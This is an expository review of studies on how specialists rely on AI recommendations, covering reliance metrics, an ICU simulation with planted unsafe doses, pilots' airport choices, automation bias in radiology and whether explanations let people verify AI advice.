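When appropriate reliance is reported as a single percentage and most of the AI's advice is right, following more of the advice raises the score even if people are no better at spotting mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), natural-language explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But the explanations made people follow the AI more by about the same amount whether it was right or wrong. Participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0% of cases without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that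 could easily be due to chance.

Schemmer's measures also leave out cases in which the specialist and the AI make the same mistake. Among the 100 cases, this happens in 2 of the 80 routine cases and 3 of the 20 edge cases. A study could therefore report excellent figures and miss the shared mistakes that are a risk when a case is new to both the specialist and the AI.

Researchers do not agree on how to measure appropriate reliance. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments published since 2018. Ten took what they call the traditional view, which compares a person's final answer with the right one and gives little weight to their first answer. Ten used Schemmer's measures, and two used a scheme based on whether the AI's influence was beneficial or detrimental. If a person and the AI are both wrong and the person doesn't change their answer,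 this counts as over-reliance in the traditional view but is not counted in Schemmer's measures. If right advice corrects a wrong first answer, the third scheme's term is "beneficial over-reliance", while the other two would count it as a success. Readers can't compare rates of over-reliance without checking which scheme each study used. Twenty of the 22 experiments used novices, so researchers have hardly tried these measures on specialists.

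### The decision-theoretic critique

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* that the usual definition of appropriate reliance leads to contradictory diagnoses. People with AI help often do worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they should follow it more. Yet most of their mistakes come from accepting wrong recommendations, which suggests that they should follow it less. Both findings can be true of the same people, since anyone who usually follows an AI will get most of their wrong answers from it.

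The definition also treats all mistakes alike. Rejecting a right recommendation hardly matters if the specialist's own judgement was just as likely to be right, and it matters a great deal if the AI was far more likely to be right. Guo and colleagues therefore measure reliance as a probability and its consequences as lost performance:

1. The reliance level is the probability that the final decision matches the AI's recommendation, given that the specialist's own answer was different.
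2. The baseline is the better of two fixed policies, always following the AI or always following the specialist.
3. The benchmark is the best result that a perfectly rational person could expect by choosing between the two answers in each case, using all the information available.
4. Reliance loss is what people lose by following the AI too often or too rarely.
5. Discrimination loss is what they lose by following it in the wrong cases.

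In the 100 cases, the baseline is 88 correct answers. Picking the right answer in all 20 disagreements would raise this to 95, but that requires hindsight. If the only useful clue is whether a case is routine, the benchmark is 90. A rational person would then follow the AI in only 12 of the 20 disagreements, the routine ones, so the best reliance level is 60%.

A specialist who always follows the AI has a reliance level of 100% and loses two decisions to over-reliance. Her colleague follows the AI in 12 of the 20 disagreements, which is the right number, but they include all eight edge cases and only four routine ones. If the AI is right in three of those four, the colleague makes 82 right decisions. Her reliance level is perfect, but she loses eight decisions because she follows the AI in the wrong cases. Telling her to trust the AI more, or to trust it less, would not help. To compare experiments,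 Guo and colleagues divide each loss by the gap between baseline and benchmark, which is two decisions here.

They applied this to a 2021 experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people answered law school admission test questions with an AI about as accurate as they were. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations failed to help because they made people rely on the AI too much. The new analysis showed that people did follow the AI too often, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of the loss in performance came from following the AI on the wrong questions, and explanations did not significantly reduce the loss from either problem.

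In another reanalysis, of a study on predicting rearrest, people who answered before seeing the AI's prediction came closer to the best level of reliance than people who saw it immediately. However, they were slightly worse at telling when to follow it. Schemmer's measures require a first answer, which a doctor on a busy ward may never form, so an experiment that uses them may change the behaviour it is meant to measure.

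Guo and colleagues point out that, in this framework, an explanation of a recommendation adds nothing for a perfectly rational person who already has the facts of the case and the recommendation. It can bring real people closer to that rational benchmark but can't raise the benchmark. An explanation that brings in outside facts, such as a guideline the doctor hadn't read, could raise it.

Nobody knows the benchmark for novel cases, because researchers estimate it from experimental results, and there are none for a case unlike any other. The framework also assumes a choice between two answers. As Guo and colleagues acknowledge, it does not cover a doctor who first estimates 0.10, sees the system propose 0.25, and settles on 0.16.

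### Applying the measures to ear disease

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, 2026) reports counts detailed enough to calculate some of these measures for specialists. At a hospital in Seoul, three professors of otology, five senior residents and five junior residents each diagnosed 100 photographs of eardrums. For the main diagnosis, they chose between a perforated eardrum, fluid behind the eardrum, and neither. Three months later they diagnosed the same photographs in a new order, and this time they could see the AI's diagnosis but no explanation.

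The AI was right on 95 of the photographs. The clinicians' first answers differed from its diagnosis in 499 of 1,300 readings, and in 395 of those they later gave the AI's answer:

| | Professors | Senior residents | Junior residents | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right without AI | 78.7% | 65.0% | 54.4% | 64.1% |
| Right with AI | 89.7% | 93.8% | 86.6% | 90.1% |
| First answer differed from the AI's | 76 | 187 | 236 | 499 |
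| Later gave the AI's answer | 50 (66%) | 157 (84%) | 188 (80%) | 395 (79%) |
| Relative AI reliance | 77–79% | 90–94% | 82–85% | about 85% |

The last row is calculated from the published counts. It gives ranges because Yi and colleagues don't report how often a clinician and the AI were both wrong. For example, the professors' first answers were wrong 64 times, and the other counts imply that the AI was also wrong in two or three of those readings. That leaves 61 or 62 mistakes that the AI's advice could have corrected, and the professors corrected 48.

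Relative self-reliance is harder to estimate, because the AI was wrong on only five photographs. The professors had a right first answer against wrong advice 12 or 13 times and kept it 11 times, which gives 85% or 92%. For all the residents together, the figure is between 59% and 67%. Compared with the residents, the professors corrected a smaller share of their own mistakes but also gave up a smaller share of their right answers. With three professors and five photographs, this could easily be due to chance.

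No group achieved complementary performance on the main diagnosis, because all three did worse with the AI than the AI did alone. The professors would have gained five percentage points by copying its answer every time. Their first answers were wrong much more often than the AI's, so they lost more by rejecting its right answers than they gained by resisting its few mistakes.

These measures assume that the advice caused each change of answer, which is doubtful when the two readings are three months apart. In 46 readings, clinicians went from a right answer to a wrong one, and in 33 of these the AI's answer was right. Yi and colleagues attribute those 33 mainly to clinicians reading the same photograph differently on different days. Some of the 395 apparent acceptances may have the same cause, and clinicians may also have learned something between the readings.

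Yi and colleagues also suggest that the AI may have led some professors to see disease where they had correctly seen none. This could explain at most two of the 15 right answers that professors changed to wrong ones, because the AI had disagreed with them in no more than two of those readings.

The photographs were also clearer than many that clinicians see. Two otologists provided the reference answers, and the researchers discarded every photograph on which the two disagreed, without recording how many. The professors' experience might have mattered more for the discarded photographs.

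## How specialists judge a recommendation

The argument for explanations depends on specialists noticing when a recommendation needs scrutiny and then acting on their doubts. The study of eardrum photographs can't test this, because it recorded the clinicians' answers but not how they reached them. Researchers at Imperial College London came closer to testing it by watching how intensive care doctors in a simulated ward responded to recommendations of dangerous doses.

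### Stopping dangerous doses

Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025), in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, recruited 38 intensive care physicians, about half of them with less than five years' experience in the field. Each physician saw six simulated adults with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection that can progress to septic shock. The room had a mannequin that the physician could examine, a working monitor, a paper chart and a researcher in the role of the nurse. Each case had four steps:

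1. The physician assessed the patient, chose a dose of fluid and a dose of noradrenaline for the next hour, and said whether they wanted a senior colleague's opinion.
2. A screen showed the AI's doses with four explanations: how much better the system rated its doses than the alternatives, their predicted effect on short-term mortality, the five most important factors, and the three most influential training cases.
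3. The physician said how far they agreed, and could change their own doses or their answer about a senior opinion.
4. The physician said whether they would stop the AI's doses if a machine were about to give them automatically.

The researchers wrote the doses themselves instead of using a real AI system. Each physician received four safe recommendations and two unsafe ones, starting with a safe one to establish some trust. The physicians believed that the system had done well on past data but that nobody had yet tested it on new patients. The unsafe doses were extreme, such as a steep increase in noradrenaline for a patient whose blood pressure was already high and whose sepsis came from infected, leaking heart valves.

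In 228 trials, physicians stopped 83% of the 76 unsafe recommendations and 29% of the 152 safe ones. This difference is good evidence that specialists notice dangerous advice when the danger is large.

The paper's abstract reports a higher figure, with 92% of clinicians rejecting unsafe recommendations and 29% rejecting safe ones. But the 92% also includes physicians who left the dose unchanged and asked for a senior opinion, on the assumption that the senior colleague would probably have rejected it. The 29% excludes such requests. Physicians wanted a senior opinion after 36% of the safe recommendations, so the comparable figure for safe advice would be between 36% and 65%. Many of the requests also had little to do with the AI, since physicians already wanted a senior opinion in 40% of trials before they saw its doses, compared with 57% after they saw unsafe ones. The 83% is therefore the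 better measure of how often physicians themselves rejected an unsafe dose.

Asking for help mattered most for the less experienced physicians, who wanted a senior opinion in 70% of trials, compared with 28% for physicians with at least five years' experience. The less experienced group stopped 79% of the unsafe doses, and the more experienced group stopped 83%. Counting requests for help as well raises these shares to 94% and 91%, but on a real night shift the extra protection depends on a senior colleague being available.

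Dangerous recommendations would probably be much rarer in practice than the one in three used in the simulation, so a larger share of the doses that physicians stop would be safe. If 50 of 1,000 recommendations were dangerous, and physicians stopped the same proportions of dangerous and safe doses as in the simulation, they would stop about 42 dangerous doses and 276 safe ones. Only about one in eight of the doses they stopped would be dangerous. Stopping a safe dose may do the patient little harm, since nobody knows the best dose in sepsis and the physicians' own first choices varied widely. But a physician's decision to stop a dose would be weak evidence that the dose was dangerous.

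Several features of the experiment made its unsafe doses easier to catch than the one recommended for the pregnant woman. Among the 19 physicians with eye-tracking data, the noradrenaline dose they finally prescribed differed from the AI's by an average of 0.30 micrograms per kilogram per minute when the advice was unsafe and 0.04 when it was safe. The pregnant woman's doctor faces a gap of 0.15. Festor and colleagues acknowledge that their strict definition of unsafe doses may have raised the stopping rate. The physicians were also under no time pressure, and the cases were mostly familiar to them because intensive care doctors routinely treat the patients' condition. The experiment does not show how often physicians would stop a moderately wrong dose for a patient unlike any they had treated.

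### What the physicians looked at

The physicians wore eye-tracking glasses, which gave usable data for 19 of the 38. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues counted fixations, the moments when the eye rests on one place (*Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, 2024). The AI screen received an average of 962 fixations when the advice was unsafe and 704 when it was safe. Most of the extra fixations were on the recommendation itself. The explanations did not receive significantly more fixations when the advice was unsafe, and neither did the chart, the monitor or the mannequin after the AI's doses appeared.

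The physicians seem to have recognised a bad dose mainly from the number, without searching for the reason behind it. Festor and colleagues saw no outward sign that the physicians tried to "debug" the advice, and question whether explanations protect patients from unsafe recommendations. That the physicians didn't look at the patient data again is less worrying because they had examined the patient and chosen a dose minutes earlier. A recommendation many times higher than their own dose may have given them no reason to start again.

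The result for explanations is also uncertain. The average explanation drew 75 fixations when the advice was safe and 94 when it was unsafe, about a quarter more. Nagendran and colleagues say they had too few participants to detect a difference of this kind, so the physicians may have consulted the explanations somewhat more when the dose looked wrong. Gaze is also an imperfect measure of use, since a physician can stare at a ranking without understanding it or take it in at a glance. The physicians rated the explanations as useful afterwards, but because every physician saw all four, the simulation can't show whether the explanations helped them stop more dangerous doses.

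### Comparing the advice with an independent answer

In the simulation, every physician committed to a dose before seeing the AI's, so they could hardly avoid comparing the two. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) observed the same kind of comparison in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, in which 26 people thought aloud while predicting incomes and classifying biographies. Some participants rejected the AI's recommendation because they felt strongly that the answer was different. Others rejected it because they thought the explanation gave weight to the wrong facts, or because they knew of a limitation that made the AI unreliable in such a case. These participants were mostly researchers and engineers working outside their own fields, but specialists appear to reject recommendations for the same three reasons.

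When an AI tool disagrees with a specialist, the specialist still has to work out which answer is wrong. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, followed radiologists in three departments of a major US hospital who were using AI tools to diagnose breast cancer, diagnose lung cancer and assess bone age. The tools often disagreed with a radiologist's first judgement and gave no reasons, which left the radiologists less certain than before. Radiologists in only one department consistently used the AI's results in their final judgements, and they put effort into working out how the AI's finding related to their own. Those in the other two left the AI's results out, which protects patients from the tool's mistakes but also gives up its help. *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, a joint statement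 by five radiology societies, warns of both this tendency to reject information from algorithms and over-reliance on it.

The comparison is only useful if the specialist's answer is independent of the advice. Zhang, Feger and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommendations*, tested this with 32 professional pilots, who had to choose an alternative airport in three simulated emergencies. All had a tablet listing nearby airports with their weather, runways, fuel and flying time. Eight pilots had only this list. Another eight also saw up to three recommended airports once the emergency began. A third group instead saw coloured warnings about possible problems at each airport, starting in normal flight, and a fourth group had both the recommendations and the warnings.

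In one scenario, a power cut closes Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The system recommends Hanover, the usual alternative, which looks good on every measure in the table. But other flights bound for Hamburg will also divert there, and Hanover is running out of room. The system doesn't account for traffic, and the researchers had told the pilots that it used only the information in the table. Four other pilots had brought up the traffic at Hanover unprompted when the researchers discussed the scenario with them beforehand.

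Six of the eight pilots with recommendations still chose Hanover without considering traffic, compared with one of the eight who had only the table. Four of eight did so with warnings alone and three of eight with both, but neither result differed significantly from the table alone. With such small groups, the size of the effect is very uncertain. But the pilots weren't short of time in this scenario, so haste can't explain the result. Professional pilots also know to consider traffic, the missing fact, which makes this a broken-leg case.

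Three pilots in the recommendation group set the system's suggestions aside and generated their own options. Two of them thought of traffic, and nobody else in the group did. Working independently may have helped them remember it, or more careful pilots may be more likely both to work independently and to think of traffic. Some pilots in the study ignored the recommendations until they had decided, then used them as confirmation. Others suggested that the system withhold its advice until the pilot has decided. One compared this with good cockpit practice, where the captain avoids naming a preferred airport first because the first officer may then not give an independent opinion.

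A few pilots also weakened the check by relaxing the system's criteria until it recommended the airport they preferred, then taking the recommendation as confirmation. Relaxing a criterion can be reasonable if it doesn't apply, but the resulting recommendation is little evidence for the choice, because the pilot adjusted the system to produce it. One pilot couldn't get the system to recommend his preferred airport however he changed the criteria, and this made him reconsider.

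A recommendation that looks wrong can also be right. In another scenario, a passenger has a heart attack over the sea between Tenerife and mainland Europe, and the system recommends diverting to Casablanca. Zhang and colleagues expected pilots to object, because those in the earlier discussion had preferred to stay in Europe. But 31 of 32 pilots chose Casablanca, including seven of the eight who saw no AI advice. Fourteen said they would generally prefer Faro in Portugal, but Casablanca was about ten minutes closer.

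### Asking what a competent colleague would do

Specialists can also judge a recommendation by the standards of their profession, even if they have no answer of their own. In *Towards Transparent Computational Agents for Air Traffic Control*, Procter, De Ath and colleagues (2026) asked controllers to think aloud while they watched two AI agents, Hawk and Falcon, direct simulated air traffic. Hawk follows fixed rules, while Falcon searches for the most efficient set of plans for many aircraft at once. For each aircraft, the display marked which other aircraft the agent was taking into account. It also showed Falcon's plans.

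The markings sometimes let controllers diagnose a mistake. Hawk treated one aircraft as a constraint on a faster one behind it, although the gap was closing at only 12 knots. The controllers concluded that Hawk was being overcautious. This is close to what supporters of explanations hope for, since the display showed which fact the agent had misjudged and the controllers knew enough to see the error. In another case, Hawk kept giving headings to an aircraft that a competent controller would have returned to its own navigation. The controllers recognized this as poor practice but couldn't work out why Hawk did it.

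Falcon's full plans gave the controllers more to check, but they found the display a lot to interpret. Repeated failures made them steadily more negative about an agent. These findings are preliminary, and the controllers were watching the traffic rather than responsible for it. Procter and colleagues don't report how often the controllers' judgements were right.

The professional standard is most reliable where the profession agrees on good practice. In an unfamiliar case, an unusual instruction may be a mistake or an improvement. An agent can be safe and still lose controllers' trust because it doesn't work as they would. Festor and colleagues describe a similar problem in sepsis, where developers hope that AI will eventually do better than current care. To do so, it must sometimes recommend something doctors would not have chosen, and the doctors then have to tell better recommendations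 from harmful ones. If they reject every unusual recommendation, they will also reject those that could help their patients most.

Zhang and colleagues found that 17 of the 32 pilots asked what the system took into account, such as whether its flying times included the approach to the runway. Only three asked why it had recommended a particular airport. In an unfamiliar case, information about what a system leaves out could be more useful than a ranking of what it used. A pilot who remembers that traffic isn't included knows to ask air traffic control about it. Still, the researchers had given the pilots the rule that would have exposed the flaw in Hanover, and most of those who received recommendations didn't apply it.

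### Learning a system's weak spots

Air traffic controllers already use tools that warn of possible conflicts between aircraft, and they have learned not to trust every warning. *Trustworthy AI* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2025) draws on observations and discussions with 12 controllers. One recalled a tool whose warnings were false at least half the time, so the skill was in weeding out the false ones. Another thought a tool was right 90% of the time but knew of situations in which it had misled them before. Controllers on the same shift also share such experiences with each other.

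*Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) describes how controllers use this knowledge. They recognise edge cases in which they should check a tool's output. They also draw on their understanding of how the tool works, and compare it with other tools. They are trained never to rely on tools alone. The research records what controllers do and say, but does not measure how many tool errors they miss.

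A controller may get many warnings from a tool in one shift and soon learn which were false. The pregnant woman's doctor has no such record for patients like her. Sharing experience can help with cases that are rare for each specialist but not for the whole group. For example, if an obstetric anaesthetist has seen the system overdose a pregnant woman and told the ward, the next doctor has been warned. But the doctor who treats the first such patient has no warning and has to discover that the dose was wrong.

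People can use a system constantly without learning how often it is wrong. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a commercial model for predicting sepsis that hundreds of US hospitals adopted before anyone had evaluated it independently. Researchers who examined 38,455 hospital stays found that the model had missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors see alerts one patient at a time. They may notice that many are false, but they can't count missed cases the same way, because those produce no alert.

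### Asking a colleague

The simulated ward study also tested whether another person could talk a physician out of a good decision. In one of each physician's two unsafe cases, a nurse following a script tried three times to change the physician's mind about whether to stop the dose. The decision stayed the same in 95% of cases. Two physicians, both from the less experienced group, first stopped an unsafe dose and then accepted it. Because each physician was challenged in only one case, Festor and colleagues can show that such influence occurs but not how common it is. A real nurse who knew the patient might be more persuasive than one following a script, and might also be right about the dose.

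A colleague who has seen the same AI advice and has no experience with the case can add little, and colleagues can also mislead. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice impaired physicians' diagnoses about as much when it was labelled as coming from an AI system as when it was labelled as coming from a human expert.

### Noticing an error without acting on it

Physicians in the simulated ward were asked only hypothetically whether they would stop a dose. The doses they actually prescribed are less reassuring. Physicians changed their prescription in 46% of trials after seeing the AI's advice, and their noradrenaline doses shifted by 0.01 on average after safe recommendations and 0.08 after unsafe ones. The weight of advice is the fraction of the distance to the recommendation that they moved, and it didn't differ significantly between safe and unsafe recommendations.

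A doctor who moves a fifth of the way towards every recommendation changes her dose much more when the advice is extreme. Her dose changes by 0.01 if the AI's is 0.05 away, and by 0.08 if it is 0.40 away. She could sincerely say that she would stop the second recommendation and still raise her own dose because of it. The results are somewhat reassuring, because the physicians who moved most towards unsafe doses also tended to ask for a senior opinion.

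*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) separately recorded whether raters detected an AI judge's errors and whether they revised their own scores. Twelve university-educated raters with teaching experience scored 12 teaching videos from 1 to 5 on ten aspects of quality, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, said how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, which left 26 usable planted errors. They told the raters that the AI could be wrong and to check it, but didn't disclose the changes.

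The raters disagreed with the AI's score on 44% of the planted errors and on 10% of the scores that were correct or nearly so. They disagreed more often when the error was larger, with the rate rising from 29% for errors of two points to 55% for errors of four. But they revised their own scores about as often in response to planted errors (21% of responses) as in response to correct scores (17%).

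Dong and colleagues take this to mean that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their own rating. These raters had already scored each video without help, so when the AI was wrong and their first score was right, they were right to keep it. A low revision rate after planted errors is therefore partly a good sign. Less encouragingly, raters were no more likely to revise after a correct AI score than after a planted error, so their disagreement did little to direct their revisions towards the cases where the AI could have helped.

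The 44% may also be too optimistic for unfamiliar cases, because the researchers removed planted errors that raters couldn't check from the video alone or on which the experts had no clear consensus. Errors that weren't planted had no such filter. The AI found one in a biology video, which placed the copying of DNA at the wrong stage of cell division. All 12 raters had accepted the explanation as essentially correct when they scored it on their own, though one said they lacked the knowledge to judge it. If the AI had made a similar mistake, the same raters would have been unlikely to notice.

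### Experience and automation bias

Dratsch and colleagues tested whether experience protects specialists from wrong advice, in an experiment Sánchez describes. They asked 27 radiologists to assign mammograms to the categories of BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. The radiologists saw a suggested category that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all right, to make the system credible, and then 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* reports a similar test in which nine readers searched brain scans for aneurysms (bulges in an artery). Some of the AI's marks were on harmless variations in the blood vessels.

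| Experience | Mammograms rated correctly, right suggestion | Mammograms rated correctly, wrong suggestion | Harmless vessels rated unremarkable, no AI | Harmless vessels rated unremarkable, false AI mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderate | 81.3% | 24.8% | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Both experiments found the largest effect in the least experienced group. The most experienced readers lost much of their accuracy on the mammograms but showed no change on the brain scans. The brain scan result rests on 30 readings per group, so it could be due to chance. The kind of advice may also have contributed to the difference, because an experienced reader can look at a marked vessel and see that it is normal, while a category for a whole mammogram is harder to check.

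The mammogram figures probably overstate how far wrong advice would lower accuracy in ordinary practice. They compare accuracy after wrong suggestions with accuracy after right ones, so part of each gap may come from the right suggestions helping. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than those of systems in clinical use, and no patient depended on the answers. But the result suggests that experienced specialists don't reliably notice when advice is wrong. Unlike the physicians in the simulated ward, the radiologists received suggestions plausible enough to pass for a colleague's opinion. Wrong recommendations in unfamiliar cases would often be plausible too.

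Teaching specialists about AI may not be enough to prevent this. In a trial that Sánchez also reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six written cases with suggestions from a language model. Physicians who received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have reduced the harm.

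Specialists may also over-rely on an AI system when it flags nothing. In another experiment in the review, ten breast-screening readers in the UK's National Health Service examined 60 cases with and without AI prompts. When the AI missed a cancer, the readers' median detection rate was 39%, compared with 71% for the same cancers without AI. The test was small and contained unusually many AI errors. But a system that doesn't recognise an unfamiliar condition may well fail to flag it. The software for diabetic eye disease, for instance, would give a specialist no warning or explanation if a patient had glaucoma.

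## What an explanation can show about whether a recommendation is right

Suppose the intensive care doctor doubts the dose of 0.25 and reads the explanation to find out whether the dose is right. She can learn this from the explanation only if explanations of wrong doses differ from those of right ones, and if she can see the difference in a patient unlike those she usually treats. An explanation may describe how the system reached its answer, make the answer sound reasonable, or let the doctor check the answer, and people easily mistake one of these for another.

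### Faithful, plausible and verifiable explanations

- A faithful explanation reports what actually produced the recommendation.
- A plausible explanation sounds reasonable to the person reading it.
- A verifiable explanation lets the reader check the recommendation itself against the case.

An explanation can have any one of these properties without the others. For example, the ward might put its sickest patients in the beds nearest the nurses, and the dosing system might learn to link bed numbers to doses. An explanation that gives "bed 4" as the main factor would then be faithful, but it would sound absurd and wouldn't let the doctor check whether 0.25 is the right dose for the woman in bed 4.

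Suppose instead that a language model writes the explanation and attributes the high dose to the patient's low blood pressure. The doctor finds this plausible, but the dose still came from the bed number, and nothing in the explanation lets her check whether the dose is right.

Another system advises a patient on simvastatin, a cholesterol drug, to avoid grapefruit juice. It learned to give this advice from old discharge letters, and a separate program attaches an entry from a drug reference book as the explanation. The explanation is verifiable because a nurse can look up the entry and see that the advice is right. However, it isn't faithful, since the entry played no part in producing the advice, and a new nurse may not find it plausible.

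Faithfulness is hard to achieve for neural networks. Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* that many explanation methods approximate the original model with a simpler one. If the simpler model matched the original fully, people could read it and the original would no longer be opaque. They conclude that such an explanation is either unfaithful or its faithfulness is unknown. Their argument doesn't rule out exact statements about a single case. A developer can rerun the dosing system with a heart rate of 95 and truthfully report that it proposes 0.12, but this leaves most of the calculation unexplained.

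For a single decision, Fok and Weld consider verifiability more important than faithfulness. People often reach an answer by intuition and work out a justification afterwards. A colleague can use that justification to check the answer, even though it doesn't describe how they found it. A full list of the weights in a large linear model is perfectly faithful, but nobody could use it to check an answer. Fok and Weld accept that faithful explanations may teach people over time what a system can do, but a doctor facing her first case of a particular kind hasn't had that time.

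### How far an explanation should change a belief

The effect that an explanation should have on the doctor's belief follows from a standard rule of probability:

odds that the advice is right, after she judges the explanation sound = odds before × P(judged sound | advice right) / P(judged sound | advice wrong)

The fraction is how often she finds the explanation sound when the advice is right, divided by how often she finds it sound when the advice is wrong. If she is equally likely to approve of the explanation in both cases, the fraction is 1 and her approval is no evidence that the advice is right.

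Take an edge case in which the system has a 60% chance of being right, so the odds are 60 to 40, or 1.5. The table gives invented rates for two doctors who read the same explanations:

| | Obstetric anaesthetist | Intensive care doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Judges the explanation sound when the advice is right | 90% | 90% |
| Judges the explanation sound when the advice is wrong | 30% | 80% |
| Chance that the advice is right if she judges the explanation sound | 82% | 63% |
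| Chance that the advice is right if she judges it unsound | 18% | 43% |

For the anaesthetist, the odds become 1.5 × 0.9 / 0.3 = 4.5, a probability of about 82%. For the intensive care doctor, they become 1.5 × 0.9 / 0.8, or about 1.7, a probability of about 63%. Although she found the explanation convincing, she learned very little from it, because the starting odds of 1.5 already meant a probability of 60%.

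The difference affects their decisions. Suppose each doctor handles 100 such cases, follows the advice when its explanation seems sound, and otherwise uses her own answer, which is right half the time. The anaesthetist would make 71 right decisions and the intensive care doctor 61. Either would make 60 by following all the advice without reading the explanations.

A specialist who lacks knowledge of the case will probably have rates closer to the intensive care doctor's. Suppose the list of factors includes a normal level of creatinine, a blood test of kidney function, as a reason against an even higher dose. Healthy pregnant women have lower creatinine than other adults, so a level that is normal for most patients can be a sign of kidney damage in pregnancy. The anaesthetist sees that the system is applying the wrong standard, but a doctor who doesn't know this about creatinine sees a familiar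 test and a comment that seems reasonable. She can still judge whether the explanation mentions sensible factors and reads well, but it may do both even if the dose is wrong.

Nobody can measure these rates for a truly novel case, but a specialist can still ask whether the explanation would have looked any different if the advice were wrong. The rule also shows why specialists shouldn't count the same information twice. Two independent explanations, each with a ratio of 3, would raise the anaesthetist's 60% to 93%. But a list of factors and a written rationale from the same system may both reflect the same mistake about pregnancy, in which case the rationale adds little evidence.

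### Checking the answer itself

Fok and Weld argue that explanations improve decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the recommendation. In their main example, an AI system predicts whether there is a way through a maze and draws the path if there is one. Finding a path can take a long time, but checking one is quick. A person can therefore accept the answers that pass the check and save her effort for the other mazes.

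A maze with no way through can't have a valid path, so the chance of judging the explanation sound when the answer is wrong is close to zero. By the odds rule, one valid path is then enough to make even a sceptic nearly certain that the maze can be solved. A drawn path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that the maze can't be solved, because there may be another path that works.

A small change to the question can remove most of the benefit of an explanation. If the task is to find the nearest of three exits, Fok and Weld expect that showing a path to the recommended exit would help little, because the person would still have to find the routes to the other two. They expect that showing the shortest path to each exit would be enough. The person would still have to trust that the system hadn't missed a shorter one.

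When verification is possible, it can make a poor system useful. Fok and Weld imagine a person who classifies 80% of images correctly on her own and works with a system that is right only 10% of the time. The system's explanations always let her tell whether it is right. She accepts its correct answers and classifies 80% of the remaining images correctly herself, for a total accuracy of 10% + 0.8 × 90% = 82%. She doesn't need to know the system's track record, and this would be a great advantage in a novel case, where there is no relevant record.

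A specialist can only partly check a diagnosis this way. If a system reports a broken wrist and marks a spot on the X-ray, a radiologist can see the fracture line there. If it reports pneumonia and marks a hazy patch in the lung, she can confirm that the patch exists, but fluid or a collapsed part of the lung can look similar. If it reports a normal X-ray, there is nothing to mark and she has to search the whole image. Fok and Weld acknowledge that people can verify an answer only if they know enough about the task to recognise a right one. A radiologist may not know enough about a disease she has never seen.

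When a doctor has to choose a treatment, she can't yet verify that the recommendation is right. The right dose of noradrenaline, for example, depends on how the patient will respond. She can check some of the steps in the explanation, such as whether the blood pressure it lists is recent and whether the guideline recommends this drug. If the reading was taken before the patient received fluids, she has a good reason to reject the dose. But the dose may still be wrong even if every step she can check is right.

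These partial checks have some value because they make a wrong recommendation less likely to look sound. Fok and Weld describe verification as a matter of degree, and they think an explanation can help by making a check easier, even if it doesn't complete it. For example, someone solving a maze would probably still save time if 90% of the path were drawn in.

Fok and Weld support their argument with 29 comparisons from published experiments. They credit explanations with complementary performance, where the team beats both the person and the AI working alone, in only five of these. All five involved mazes or questions with an answer that people could check. Teams also achieved complementary performance in three others, but they did so without explanations too, when people saw only recommendations and confidence scores. The pattern fits the argument well, but Fok and Weld decided which explanations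 allowed verification after the results were published, so it supports the argument less strongly than a successful prediction would.

They also explain why rankings of factors and heat maps seldom expose mistakes. A system can be wrong for a believable reason, so nothing in the explanation looks wrong. It can also be right for a bad reason. The woman in bed 4 may need the high dose even if the system based it on her bed number, and a doctor who rejects the dose on those grounds would then be making a mistake. Even a doctor who avoids that mistake has to work out the dose from scratch, so the explanation saves no time.

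Afroogh and colleagues would abandon most after-the-fact explanations and instead have qualified experts test systems against established knowledge and real outcomes. Such testing would help least with patients unlike those in the tests.

### Evidence and explanations in fact-checking

Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, studied what people do when they can compare an AI system's answer with its sources. They recruited 208 crowdworkers without fact-checking expertise. Each participant saw eight claims, along with the system's verdict on each, its stated certainty and two documents they could open. Half of the verdicts were wrong. Participants chose whether to use each verdict or do more research.

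One claim was that a windmill could never generate as much energy as it takes to build one. A document showed that this claim was based on half of a quotation. According to the full quotation, a badly placed windmill might never generate that much energy, but one on a good site could do so within three years. Readers who know nothing about the AI system can see from this that the claim is misleading.

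One group also received an explanation of the verdict, and another received an explanation of why the system was more or less certain. The remaining participants received only a sentence restating the verdict and how certain the system was.

| | Used a right verdict | Used a wrong verdict | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explanation of the verdict | 76.1% | 39.5% | 1.9 |
| Explanation of the uncertainty | 71.4% | 32.1% | 2.2 |
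| No real explanation | 72.8% | 35.5% | 2.1 |

Participants in all three groups could tell right verdicts from wrong ones to some extent. The groups did not differ significantly, and the explanations had no clear effect. Participants said they had used the documents in 68% of their decisions, more than any other source of information.

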